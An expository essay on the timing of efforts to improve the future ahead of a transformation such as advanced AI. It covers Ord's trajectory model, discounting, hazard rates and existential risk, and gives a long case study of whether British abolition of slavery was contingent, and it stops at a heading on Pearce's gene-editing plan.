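# When early action on a transformation of humanity is worth more than later action

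## What it means for early action to be worth more

People who want to reduce suffering, or to improve the future more broadly, have to choose whether to spend their money and working years now or hold some back for later. The choice matters most to those who expect a transformation of humanity, a change so large that most earlier ways of influencing the world stop working or work differently after it. Biotechnology, advanced AI or a lasting change in who holds power might bring one about. The philosopher Toby Ord uses such a threshold in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought on when AI will transform the world. His markers for the threshold include AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord warns that plans that produce results only after that point are likely to suffer serious disruption.

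Some people who think about this worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Others hold a suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering. These concerns overlap, but they can lead to different judgments of the same future. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy while keeping a small fraction of its inhabitants in torment, many people might think it had fulfilled most of its potential, but by a suffering-focused standard it could still be a catastrophe larger than any in history. This disagreement affects timing because whether people should want a transformation sooner depends partly on whether they think the present world contains more bad than good.

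### Three effects of acting

An action before a transformation can bring it forward, so that a change that was coming anyway arrives sooner. It can provide interim relief, reducing suffering between now and the transformation. Or it can make a lasting change, altering what the world is like afterwards. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, made nearly the same distinctions under other names: speeding up development, proximate benefits and trajectory changes. One act can do several of these things. Saving a child's life is a proximate benefit, and it may also very slightly speed up the economic development of the child's country.

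Beckstead treats preventing an existential catastrophe as the extreme case of a trajectory change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that existential risk already covers many other trajectory changes, since it includes humanity becoming permanently stuck in a condition radically worse than it could have reached. Beckstead's wider category is still useful for milder cases, where a constitution or a moral norm makes the future somewhat better or worse for a very long time.

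To illustrate the differences in timing, suppose that suffering runs at 100 units a year and that a transformation in year 20 will end it, so 2,000 units lie ahead. Suppose also that the transformation might go wrong, in which case suffering would run at 10,000 units a year for the next 1,000 years.

Bringing the transformation forward by two years saves two years of suffering at the present rate, or 200 units. Halving suffering in the meantime saves 50 units a year, which comes to 1,000 if the work begins now and 500 if it begins in year 10. Cutting the chance of the bad outcome by one percentage point saves 1 per cent of 10 million units, or 100,000, whether people achieve the cut in year 1 or year 19. By year 21 they can no longer make that cut, because the transformation has already gone well or badly.

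| Action | Units saved if done now | If done in year 10 | If done after year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the transformation forward by two years | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Halve suffering until it comes | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Cut the chance of the bad outcome by one percentage point | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

The size of the last figure depends entirely on the numbers chosen. If a whole percentage point seems far out of reach, using a hundredth of a point instead reduces the saving to 1,000 units, the same as interim relief. How each effect depends on time is less sensitive to those numbers. Each year of delay immediately takes 50 units from interim relief, whereas the benefit of lasting change stays intact for almost twenty years of delay and is then lost completely.

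Acting before the transformation need not mean acting as soon as possible. Suppose a group is choosing between two reforms, one of which would lower the chance of disaster while the other would raise it, and expects to know by year 12 which is which. Unlike a group handing out painkillers, which has no such reason to wait, this group loses nothing by waiting until year 12 and may avoid doing great harm.

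The effects also interfere with one another. If the transformation is brought forward to year 18, halving suffering from now on saves 900 units instead of 1,000, because there are only eighteen years of suffering left to relieve. Worse, a nineteen-year project to prevent the bad outcome would finish a year too late, so bringing the transformation forward would have gained 200 units and lost 100,000.

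### How far the change was coming anyway

All these sums compare the world with an action to the world without it, where somebody else may do much the same thing. People often say that a transformation is inevitable, whoever acts. They may mean that the outcome is inevitable, so humanity will get there sooner or later. They may mean that the date is inevitable, so the transformation will come at about a certain time however hard anyone pushes or resists. Or they may mean that the form is inevitable, so it will have the same features, rules and beneficiaries whoever brings it about. People can easily argue that the outcome is inevitable and then talk as if the date and the form were too.

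Beckstead's examples illustrate the difference between these claims. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. The outcome was inevitable, and Edison mostly changed the date. Typists would probably have settled on some standard keyboard layout, but it could easily have been one other than QWERTY, which is now hard to replace because so many people have learned it. The adoption of QWERTY was contingent, meaning that it depended on particular people or events and might never have happened. The wording of the US Constitution was also contingent. The men who wrote it could easily have produced a different document, and the one they produced still affects policy and is hard to amend.

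Nobody can bring a transformation forward if its date is inevitable, or make a lasting change by shaping its form if that form is inevitable. If only the outcome is inevitable, nobody can prevent the transformation, but people can still influence its timing and consequences. Interim relief is worth something in all three cases. Partial inevitability also reduces how much one person's work adds. In the worked example, if other people would have brought the transformation forward by eighteen months anyway, someone whose help increases that to two years has added only six months, worth 50 units.

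### The future as a curve

To compare such effects over very long periods, Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a book chapter of 2025, draws the future as a curve. Time runs along the horizontal axis. The height of the curve, v(t), is the value of the world at each moment, in units of value per year. Ord calls the curve humanity's trajectory, and the area under it, from now until humanity's end at time τ, is the total value of the future:

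V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

The value of an action is the area between the old curve and the new one. What the height represents depends on a person's theory of value. A classical utilitarian would plot happiness minus suffering, while someone who counts only suffering would plot a curve that never rises above zero. Ord's framework requires that value can be at least roughly added up and that each portion of it belongs to a particular time. This excludes, for instance, a theory that judges history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Ord also leaves personal freedoms and unbreakable rules outside the framework, so an action that adds value may still be impermissible.

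A year of happiness or misery gets the same weight in these sums whenever it occurs. Economists would call this a zero rate of pure time preference, though most of them discount the future. Ord accepts the usual reasons for discounting money, which are that money invested early grows and that later recipients will probably be richer and gain less from each dollar. Neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. Ord also finds impatience a weak reason to discount. People may want their own treats sooner, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations, and there are strong moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live. The possibility that nobody will be around to benefit does matter, but Ord prefers to represent it with explicit probabilities rather than include it in a discount rate. Undiscounted value might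 also add up to infinity, which Ord avoids by considering only futures of finite length.

The choice of discount rate can by itself settle the question of timing. At 3 per cent a year, the 100,000 units in the worked example shrink to about 1,800, while the 1,000 units of interim relief shrink only to about 750.

### Advancing everything by a short time

Suppose a burst of effort moves everything forward together, from science and technology to institutions and moral norms, so that humanity reaches every later stage earlier by a short time d. Ord calls this an advancement. It shifts the whole curve left by d, so humanity skips the first stretch of it. Because d is short, that stretch is close to a rectangle with width d and height v₀, the current value rate, so the loss is about v₀ × d.

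What happens at the other end depends on why humanity's story stops. If the end date is fixed, say because the sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, humanity now has an extra stretch of length d just before it, lived at roughly the final value rate, v_τ. The gain there is about v_τ × d, and the advancement as a whole is worth

(v_τ − v₀) × d

But perhaps humanity ends through its own development, by exhausting its resources or by inventing a weapon that destroys it. Then sliding the curve to the left may move the end forward by d too. Nothing replaces the stretch that humanity skipped, and the advancement is worth

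−v₀ × d

The approximation is good. If value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, each rectangle is accurate to within 5 per cent for a shift of up to a year. No one is likely to achieve a shift of a full year, which Ord thinks might take about a year's work from everyone alive.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares advancing progress with a moving end to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. Historical evidence that progress has made lives longer, freer and more prosperous doesn't settle whether an extra year of it would help, because that evidence doesn't bear on what will end humanity. Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely, but advancing progress can be worthwhile even if a fixed end is unlikely. If the final years are ten times as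 good as the present ones, an advancement gains nine units of value with a fixed end for every unit it loses with a moving one, so a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end is enough to break even.

The moving-end formula gives a positive number only if v₀ is negative, meaning that the bad in the present world outweighs the good. Advocates of progress rarely believe this. One reader of Ord's essay did, because he or she thought the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the positive value of human lives, and so wanted to skip the current track. Ord answered that this could well be correct, though it is very far from the usual case for progress.

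Someone who counts only suffering can rewrite both formulas using s₀, the present rate of suffering, and s_τ, the final rate. With a moving end, an advancement prevents s₀ × d of suffering, which is a gain as long as anyone suffers now. With a fixed end, it prevents (s₀ − s_τ) × d, which is a gain only if the last years contain less suffering than the present ones. People who give suffering priority without ignoring everything else first have to judge whether present suffering, at its higher weight, exceeds present good. The strict version also proves too much, because by the same arithmetic any shortening of history counts as a gain. The reasons against shortening history then come from the part of morality that Ord leaves outside the framework, such as rules against harming people.

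The fixed end can also give a suffering-focused person a reason to oppose haste. If the disaster in the worked example would last until a fixed calendar date, bringing the transformation forward by two years still saves 200 units, but it also adds two years of disaster at 10,000 units a year, multiplied by the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out at a 1 per cent chance, and above that the earlier transformation increases expected suffering.

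### Speed-ups that were bound to happen

A speed-up looks much bigger than an advancement. Ord uses the term for progress that runs permanently faster, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Because the lead keeps growing, a speed-up is worth more the longer humanity's future lasts, whereas a one-year advancement is worth as much over a million years as over a billion, unless surviving longer also brings humanity to a better state.

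A speed-up that was going to happen anyway, however, is only an advancement. Farming greatly accelerated human development, but people took it up independently in at least five parts of the world. If the earliest farmers had not, others would have done so somewhat later. The earliest farmers therefore brought the acceleration forward, and their effect should be measured against a world where farming started later, not one of permanent foraging. Ord is less sure about the industrial revolution, since scholars dispute whether it would ever have happened if it had not started as it did. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so there may be speed-ups that would not otherwise have happened.

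Ord applies the same test to changes that raise the curve. A scientific discovery makes life better from then on, but if another scientist would have made it a decade later, the first scientist improved life only for that decade. Saving something irreplaceable from destruction passes the test. Improving humanity's values may also pass if it happens shortly before a lock-in, a state in which values, rulers or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time.

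Reducing existential risk passes this test almost by definition, because the loss it prevents is irreversible. Ord models it as multiplying the expected value of the whole future, so raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent raises that value by 1.25 per cent. If the future lasts a million years, the lifespan of a typical species, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the coming dangers. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. The comparison assumes that the gap between final and present value is about as large as the average value of the future, but the gap would have to be far larger to reverse the result.

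### Whether effects last

Vasco Grilo, commenting on the essay about progress, doubted that any of this matters for real decisions. Grilo thought the effects of interventions that can be measured accurately, such as those in global health, fade to nothing within years, decades or at most centuries. Grilo considered a permanent shift of everything by one year so unlikely and untestable that it has no practical value for choosing between causes.

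Ord replied that the thought experiment moves the entire state of the world. If people in 999 had possessed everything that people actually had in 1000, it is hard to see what would have stopped later generations from having 2025's technology in 2024. The quality of life in 3000 will depend mainly on how far civilisation has developed by then and hardly at all on the date. But Ord conceded that health programmes are not attempts to advance progress and probably have no permanent effect of this kind. Ord thinks permanent effects are more likely to come from changes that reach across many sectors or advance the frontier of knowledge, technology or institutions.

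Another reader of the essay showed that the moving-end result does not need a neat one-year shift. If the chance of extinction in any year depends only on how advanced humanity is, a jump to a more advanced stage removes the value people would have created on the way there, however unpredictable the rest of history is. The result requires that humanity would very probably have reached the later stage without the jump. Grilo was not persuaded, because he thought a model without data could not show where to put resources.

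The chapter on trajectories contains a formula that partly addresses Grilo's point. If a lead of d fades out by some date, leaving the world as it would have been anyway, the advancement is worth d times the change in the value rate between now and that date. Its value then no longer depends on humanity's end. The formula applies to the worked example, where bringing the transformation forward by two years saves 200 units because the rate rises from minus 100 to zero.

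Grilo's objection therefore counts against lasting change, but not against bringing forward or interim relief. Grilo put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at around one in ten million, and held that no conceivable intervention lowers the near-term risk by more than an astronomically small amount for its cost. Anyone who accepts that, and extends it to other lasting changes, should leave out the 100,000 units and relieve present suffering without delay. However, the evidence that effects fade comes from programmes that never aimed at lasting change, so it is a weak guide to the effects of writing a constitution such as the American one, which has affected policy for more than two centuries.

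### When nobody knows the date

The worked example put the transformation in year 20, but in practice people have only probabilities. A convenient way to state them is as a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected wait is one divided by 0.1, or about ten years. There is an even chance that the event comes within seven years, and a 12 per cent chance that it has still not come after twenty. If ten years pass without it, the expected wait is another ten years.

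Hazard rates also complicate Ord's case in which progress brings forward humanity's end. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from a model in which the yearly chance of a human-made catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If that chance never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and faster progress cannot make it more likely. If the chance falls fast enough, humanity has a dangerous period to get through, and a leap forward in technology shortens it. With a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year for fifty years and none afterwards, humanity's chance of survival is 60.5 per cent. Skipping two of the dangerous years raises it to 61.7 per cent. Ord grants that an advancement that skips risk in this way could be good even if it brings all the later risk forward.

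The disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If it comes from remaining at a stage where people have terrible weapons and poor defences, moving on quickly helps. If it comes from the steps themselves, so that each dangerous experiment carries its own chance of disaster, doing the same experiments earlier does not change the chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through both cases and warn that their basic result holds only when everything relevant to safety accelerates together. In one of their examples, technology speeds up while protective measures improve on their own timetable, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They still favour speed overall, partly because richer societies will pay more for safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), a revised version, concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive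 and may easily be high.

An uncertain date reduces the difference between acting before the transformation and acting as soon as possible. If the worked example has a 10 per cent annual hazard rate instead of a fixed date of year 20, halving suffering from now on saves 500 units in expectation. Starting in year 10 saves about 175, because there is only a 35 per cent chance that the transformation is still to come. With the fixed date, cutting the chance of disaster kept its full value for nearly twenty years. With the hazard rate, it is worth 100,000 units if done at once, 90,000 after a year's delay and about 35,000 after ten. Waiting a year makes sense only if what people learn or build in that time improves their action by more than a ninth.

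How steep that slope is depends on the transformation. For AI, Ord's median date in the Forethought essay on timelines is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded that July, Ord says transformative AI is likely a decade away. Those figures imply a hazard rate that changes over time. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is a little over 4 per cent a year. The rate then has to rise to between 6 and 7 per cent to reach an even chance by 2038, and averages less than 2 per cent a year for the rest of the 100-year range.

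Ord considers slow projects such as writing a book, which takes around five years to have an effect. A one-in-five chance of being too late still leaves 80 per cent of the book's expected value, a smaller loss than many people in the field assume. But Ord also expects work on AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, which is a separate and sometimes stronger reason to value early work in those areas. After accounting for both the deadline and neglectedness, Ord guesses that what would otherwise be someone's best option remains the best about half the time if it takes five to ten years to pay off.

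## The abolition of slavery

The campaign that ended slavery in the British Empire is the best-studied case of reformers who may have caused a great change or may only have made it happen sooner. If slavery was going to end during the nineteenth century anyway, the abolitionists spared people some decades of it. If it might otherwise have survived to the present, they made a lasting change, perhaps one of the largest in history. Historians have argued about this since the 1940s, and philosophers have joined in more recently because they want to know how much a small group can do for the distant future.

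### From Germantown to Brazil

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery. They appealed to the Golden Rule and asked whether people who bought slaves were any better than people who stole them. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) lists a few other early objectors, including the Quaker missionary William Edmundson, who spoke against slavery in 1676, and the New England judge Samuel Sewall, who published a pamphlet against it in 1700, after which some people may have doubted his sanity. Meanwhile slavery became ordinary even in places that later turned against it. In 1703 about 42 per cent of New York households held slaves. Quakers held them too, and did not come to treat slaveholding as grounds for expulsion until the 1760s and 1770s.

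In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade in London. They campaigned against the trade rather than slavery itself, expecting slavery to decline once ships stopped bringing new captives. Hundreds of thousands of people signed their petitions, and many gave up sugar grown by slaves. The House of Commons voted for gradual abolition of the trade in 1792, but the Lords postponed it, and alarm at the French Revolution then turned British politics against reform of any kind.

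Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. The Act freed nobody already in the colonies, and slavery there did not die out as the campaigners had hoped. They spent years on schemes to register slaves and improve their treatment before founding a new society in 1823 and beginning to press for emancipation. The Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, though most had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending.

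Britain also used treaties, bribes and its navy to stop other countries' slave trades. Slavery itself lasted longer. The United States freed about four million people in 1865, after a civil war, and Brazil freed its last 700,000 or so in 1888, two centuries after the Germantown protest.

### Whether slavery was dying anyway

The best-known argument that abolition was inevitable is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped to pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that the new industrial economy then no longer needed the West Indian plantations. In his account, Parliament ended the slave trade because the sugar colonies were in decline, and slavery was already failing when Parliament abolished it in 1833.

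Seymour Drescher attacked the claim of decline in *Econocide* (1977), using the kind of trade statistics that Williams had relied on. According to The New York Review of Books, Drescher found that trade between Britain and the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century, and that the islands' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century. If Drescher is right, the long decline began well after Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, not before it, as Williams had argued.

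The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, sides with Drescher in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He points to what abolition cost Britain. The price of sugar in British shops rose by about half after emancipation, and suppressing the slave trade cost almost 2 per cent of national income each year from 1807 to 1867. Governments don't usually pay so much to end something that is about to end by itself. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he could think of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable, although profits had fallen in some colonies, such as Barbados.

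This is strong evidence that slavery was not about to collapse around 1807, but weaker evidence about what would have happened by 1880 or 1930. Machines might eventually have made slave labour pointless, but MacAskill replies that mechanical harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, and that owners had always used slaves for work that machines did not threaten, as servants, as craftsmen and for sex. Brown adds that slaves also served as soldiers and government officials. Industrialisation could therefore have reduced the number of slaves for a century or more without making slavery illegal anywhere.

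Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that in the 1970s researchers disproved Williams's claim about falling profits, but that his claim about the rise of free-market ideology after American independence has held up better. The second claim also led historians to look for other changes across British society that might have doomed slavery, such as the spread of Enlightenment values.

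### Why the campaign began in the 1780s

Long before abolition, Roman and medieval lawyers called slavery contrary to nature while accepting it as a custom of nations. Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) underlies most of MacAskill's account, therefore thinks historians have to explain why people who disapproved of slavery began to act against it. He told 80,000 Hours that he walks past homeless people on his way to work in New York, thinks this should not happen, and goes on to his office. He thinks it is normal for people not to act on their moral beliefs, and that a mass movement is the strange exception.

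His explanation starts with the American Revolution. Colonists who resisted Parliament got no help from appealing to British rights, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. They appealed to natural rights instead, and the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked why Africans did not have those too. British writers called the rebels hypocrites for keeping slaves, and the rebels answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side intended to free anyone, but by blaming each other they stopped treating slavery as simply the way the world worked. Once slavery was somebody's fault, opposing it became a way to show virtue, and this required little sacrifice from people in Britain, where hardly anyone kept slaves.

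After Britain lost the American War of Independence, some of its elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire, and a few reformers used the opportunity to campaign against the slave trade. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown considers Thomas Clarkson the most important of them. Clarkson was in his twenties, wanted to make a name for himself, and was the first to imagine a national public campaign against the trade. Brown doubts that any of this would have happened if the colonies had stayed British, because Americans who rebelled over a tax on tea would hardly have let London tell them how to treat their slaves.

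Brown thinks luck mattered most at the beginning, before an antislavery movement existed. From 1787 to 1838 an antislavery lobby was always at work in Britain, and it won when politics shifted for unrelated reasons. In 1806, after the prime minister William Pitt died, a ministry that included several long-standing opponents of the slave trade came to power and lasted about a year. In 1832 the Reform Act widened the franchise and produced a Parliament much less friendly to the planters. Whether abolition was contingent therefore depends on the starting date. Brown sees little sign in 1750 that it was coming. Once a movement existed, he thinks, some law against slavery or the trade became far more likely, and the campaigners of the 1820s may mostly have determined its timing.

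Michael Taylor, a historian whom MacAskill cites, thinks that if Parliament had not passed emancipation by 1838, it could have taken decades longer or stalled altogether, because two leading campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, had died by then.

### Resistance by the enslaved

Most of the people in this account were never enslaved, and many historians now object to telling the story that way. Sinha, in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, criticises David Brion Davis, the leading American historian of antislavery thought, for tending to ignore Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, whose writings were crucial to the movement against the trade. She also gives more weight to the revolution in Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue. Enslaved people rose there in 1791, destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas, and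 by 1804 had founded an independent state. No other slave rebellion succeeded to that extent. Davis also wrote about Haiti, but thought historians had come to exaggerate how much revolts contributed to abolition.

Resistance clearly helped to end slavery in the United States. According to a review of Patrick Rael's *Eighty-Eight Years* in Reviews in History, escapes, revolts and Black protest provoked slaveholders into ever harsher and less democratic measures. Those measures frightened white northerners, few of whom cared much about slaves, into defending their own liberties. When the slaveholding states seceded, enslaved and free Black people worked to turn a war for the Union into a war against slavery. Rael also finds that slavery survived longest where planters had political power and close ties to finance. This helps to explain why slavery ended in the British colonies, where planters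 had to obey a Parliament across the ocean, thirty years before it ended in the United States.

Enslaved people had resisted for centuries without ending slavery, so resistance alone cannot explain the timing of abolition. In Britain, resistance and the campaign worked together. The Jamaican rebellion that began at Christmas 1831 drew attention to the colonies and helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. But enslaved people would have kept rebelling even if nobody had founded a committee in London, which is a reason to doubt that slavery would have survived indefinitely in the colonies.

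### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill uses abolition to illustrate a general way of measuring what an event is worth in the long run. An event brings about some state of affairs, such as the legal freedom of people who had been slaves. Its *significance* is the average value that this state adds per year. Its *persistence* is how long the state lasts. Its *contingency* is the share of that time which the world would have missed if the event had not happened. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define the terms so that multiplying them gives the value of the event. Let T be the time the state lasts, ΔT the part of that time that is due to the event, and ΔV the value the event adds. Then

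significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

and the product of the three is ΔV. In their example a state of affairs would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, and the event adds the first and fourth. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average over the two added periods. The product is 9, which is also what one gets by adding 1 and 8.

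MacAskill's discussion of slavery is mainly about how contingent abolition was. He asks whether it resembles electricity, which people were more or less bound to use once they had the idea, or the necktie, which spread around the world but might easily not have. He takes seriously the historian David Eltis's view that the rise of liberal thought in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, since people who believed in equal rights could not consistently defend slavery. But he points out that liberal societies have long tolerated such inconsistencies. The United States conscripted almost two million men for the Vietnam War, and Mississippi ran a prison farm much like a slave plantation, ending its worst practices only in the 1970s. MacAskill finds merit in both Eltis's view and Brown's, and concludes that if history had gone differently, the modern world might still have widespread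 legal slavery.

MacAskill's critics think he credits the wrong people. Schliesser (2022), a philosopher, complains in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill calls the Quaker agitator Benjamin Lay a "moral entrepreneur" but has little to say about revolution, war or buying off slaveowners. Schliesser could not recall any mention of the American Civil War. MacAskill does report the £20 million paid to slaveowners, but as evidence of how much Britain would pay for a moral cause. Brown explains the payment differently, arguing that many rich people disliked both slavery and the precedent of confiscating property, and that paying the owners left the principle of property intact.

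*What We Owe the Past*, published in the journal Logos, accuses MacAskill of misusing his sources. He cites the historian Robin Blackburn against the economic explanation, although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. He also leaves out Lay's hostility to the values of the marketplace, which Lay's biographer treats as central. These objections don't refute the main point that abolition needed people to fight for it, but they suggest that more forces favoured abolition than MacAskill allows for. Each additional force makes it more likely that slavery would have ended without the London campaign.

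### A movement that succeeded only once

Much of the case that abolition was contingent rests on the observation that only one society produced a lasting movement against slavery. 80,000 Hours argues that if abolition had been inevitable, several societies should have produced such movements, much as inventors in different places have come up with the same device. Elsewhere, people objected to particular kinds of slavery, as when Islamic revivals in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, or they abolished it for a time. Several Chinese rulers tried to reform or end slavery, but it kept returning under new dynasties until 1909.

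But because the first movement succeeded, we cannot observe whether another would have arisen independently. After 1815 Britain was the strongest power in the world and pressed other countries to abolish slavery. A country that would have developed its own movement in 1860 or 1900 came under British pressure first. The lack of independent movements after 1787 is therefore hardly evidence at all.

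The long absence of an abolition movement before 1787 is better evidence, but its implications depend on how long a movement had been possible. The historian Robert Fogel wrote that slavery stood above criticism for 3,000 years. If conditions were equally favourable throughout, one movement in that time suggests a hazard rate of about 1 in 3,000 a year, and without Clarkson's committee people might have waited thousands of years for another. If a movement instead became possible only around 1750, when Britain had a powerful Parliament, a large reading public and a fashion for natural rights, then one appeared within forty years. That suggests a rate nearer 1 in 40 a year, and if the committee had failed, another movement might have come along in a generation or two. A single success fits both accounts equally well. Choosing between them requires knowing which conditions a movement needed,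 which is what the historians were disputing.

It is also not obvious that the right number is one. Vermont abolished slavery in 1777, ten years before the London committee met, and most of the northern United States had followed by 1804. France abolished it in 1794, and Haiti ended it by force. Brown maintains that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or pressure, though he thinks Massachusetts might well have acted alone. Some of these cases share causes with the British one. Quakers and the American Revolution contributed to abolition in the northern states too, and the founder of the French abolitionist society was inspired by meeting Clarkson in London. Haiti is the hardest to fit into a count of one. It can be excluded only if "movement" means people who were not slaves themselves, which is mostly how Brown uses the word.

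Several abolitions took place around the Atlantic within about thirty years, which suggests a common cause. This makes it less likely that they all depended on Clarkson or on one committee, but they could all still have depended on the American Revolution. Wyman-McCarthy finds the same division between Brown, who stresses the contingency of the moment, and MacAskill, who stresses the contingency of what activists chose to do. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one.

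### What the campaign was worth

MacAskill's formula shows how much depends on this dispute. Take one year of slavery avoided by one person as the unit of value, and count only the 800,000 people whom Parliament freed in 1833, or the same number of people in their place later on. Significance is then 800,000 units a year. If slavery in the colonies would have ended N years later anyway, contingency is N / T, and the campaign is worth

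800,000 × T × (N / T) = 800,000 × N

If slavery would have ended later anyway, persistence cancels out and only the years gained count, as with Ord's example of a scientific discovery that someone else would have made a decade later. If slavery would never have ended without the campaign, contingency is 1 and the campaign is worth 800,000 × T, where T is how long freedom lasts.

| When slavery in the colonies would otherwise have ended | Years gained | Person-years of slavery avoided |
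|---|---|---|
| 1888, as in Brazil | 55 | 44 million |
| 1894 | 61 | 49 million |
| Never, counting only up to 2026 | 193 | 154 million |
| Never, if freedom lasts 1,000 years | 1,000 | 800 million |

The date of 1894 comes from the abolitionist leader Fowell Buxton, who reportedly said in 1824 that he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years. The Brazilian date is probably too early an estimate of when slavery would have ended without the campaign, because British pressure helped to end it in Brazil. Brown told 80,000 Hours that slavery could have continued into the early twentieth century, which would make N at least 70. He was giving a reason to expect that abolition would have come much later, rather than that it would never have come.

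The rows can be combined by weighting each by its probability. Someone who thinks there was a 90 per cent chance of a 55-year delay and a 10 per cent chance that slavery would have lasted as long as freedom will now last, say 1,000 years, should expect a gain of 149.5 years, or about 120 million person-years. Two-thirds of that gain comes from the 10 per cent chance. A modest probability that abolition was contingent can therefore account for most of the estimate, so MacAskill needs only to show that the idea is plausible.

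These figures are crude. They leave out the slave trade and every other country, and adding the American figure alone would multiply them by five. They also count no harm after legal freedom, though Brown points out that people in many places kept working under conditions almost indistinguishable from slavery, and that European powers later used the suppression of slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa. Freedom does not necessarily last, either. Napoleon restored slavery eight years after France abolished it, and Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War.

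The case for the campaign hardly depends on the larger figures. In *What We Owe The Future*, a review with the same title as MacAskill's book, Piper accepts that slavery could have lasted decades or even centuries longer without the abolitionists. But she thinks their work was justified mostly by its benefits to the people then enslaved and to their children and grandchildren. Someone who distrusts all forecasts beyond a lifetime can still credit the campaign with the 44 million person-years in the first row.

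### A century too early

The Germantown Quakers made most of the moral case against slavery in 1688, but their protest had almost no effect. Their local meeting passed it up to higher meetings, which declined to act, and it was then forgotten until 1844. The Quakers acted too early to succeed, because the result they wanted depended on conditions they could not create.

Other Quakers had to be persuaded first, and many of them owned slaves. Where slavery supported the whole economy, as in Barbados, Quakers who objected to it were quickly silenced. In Britain, few people gave it any thought. Wyman-McCarthy describes distance as the biggest barrier before the late eighteenth century, since slavery took place "beyond the line", in a part of the world where Europeans expected lower moral standards. And until the quarrel with America, no powerful group had anything to gain by calling slavery a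 crime. Ten times as many protesters in 1688 would have faced the same obstacles. Even in the 1770s, rich London Quakers congratulated American Quakers on giving up their slaves but refused to lobby Parliament about the slave trade.

Early protest may still have helped in a slower way. Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, so objections to slavery could survive among them for decades. Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, tormented his fellow Quakers with theatrical protests. Most of them thought him a crank, but by the late eighteenth century abolitionist Quakers were hanging his portrait in their homes. When the Revolution made slavery a political issue, the Quakers already had an agreed position, a network across the Atlantic and, in Benezet, an experienced publicist. It is hard to say how much of this they owed to the protesters of the 1680s. Brown connects the Quakers'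 change of mind to a worry in the mid-eighteenth century that they had become less devout than their grandparents, and that worry might have turned them against slavery without any earlier protest.

The campaigners after 1787 also failed most of the time, but conditions were better. Suppose that a favourable Parliament has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any year and lasts only a year, like the ministry of 1806. A lobby that keeps going for fifty years has a 92 per cent chance of being active when one arrives. A lobby that forms only when it sees its chance will probably be too late. In 1688 the yearly chance was far smaller. If it was 1 in 1,000, fifty years of lobbying would have had about a 5 per cent chance of meeting the right Parliament, and the lobbyists would not have lived to learn whether they had been wise to try. It was better to persuade other Quakers to free the people they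 held, which relieved suffering at once and built the group that was ready a century later.

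## Genetic engineering of human beings

Some people now call a plan to end all suffering "abolition". The plan, proposed by the British philosopher David Pearce, relies mainly on changing human genes. Pearce (2026) says he chose the word to recall the campaign against slavery, a practice that many people had considered natural or inevitable until it ended.

Doctors already edit the genes of living patients. In 2023 American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Patients who receive it do not pass the changes on. Heritable editing would alter sperm, eggs or embryos, so a child would be born with the change and could pass it on. If heritable editing could end suffering, people who care about suffering have a reason to hurry. But it might also do irreversible harm, which is a reason to wait.

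### Pearce's plan

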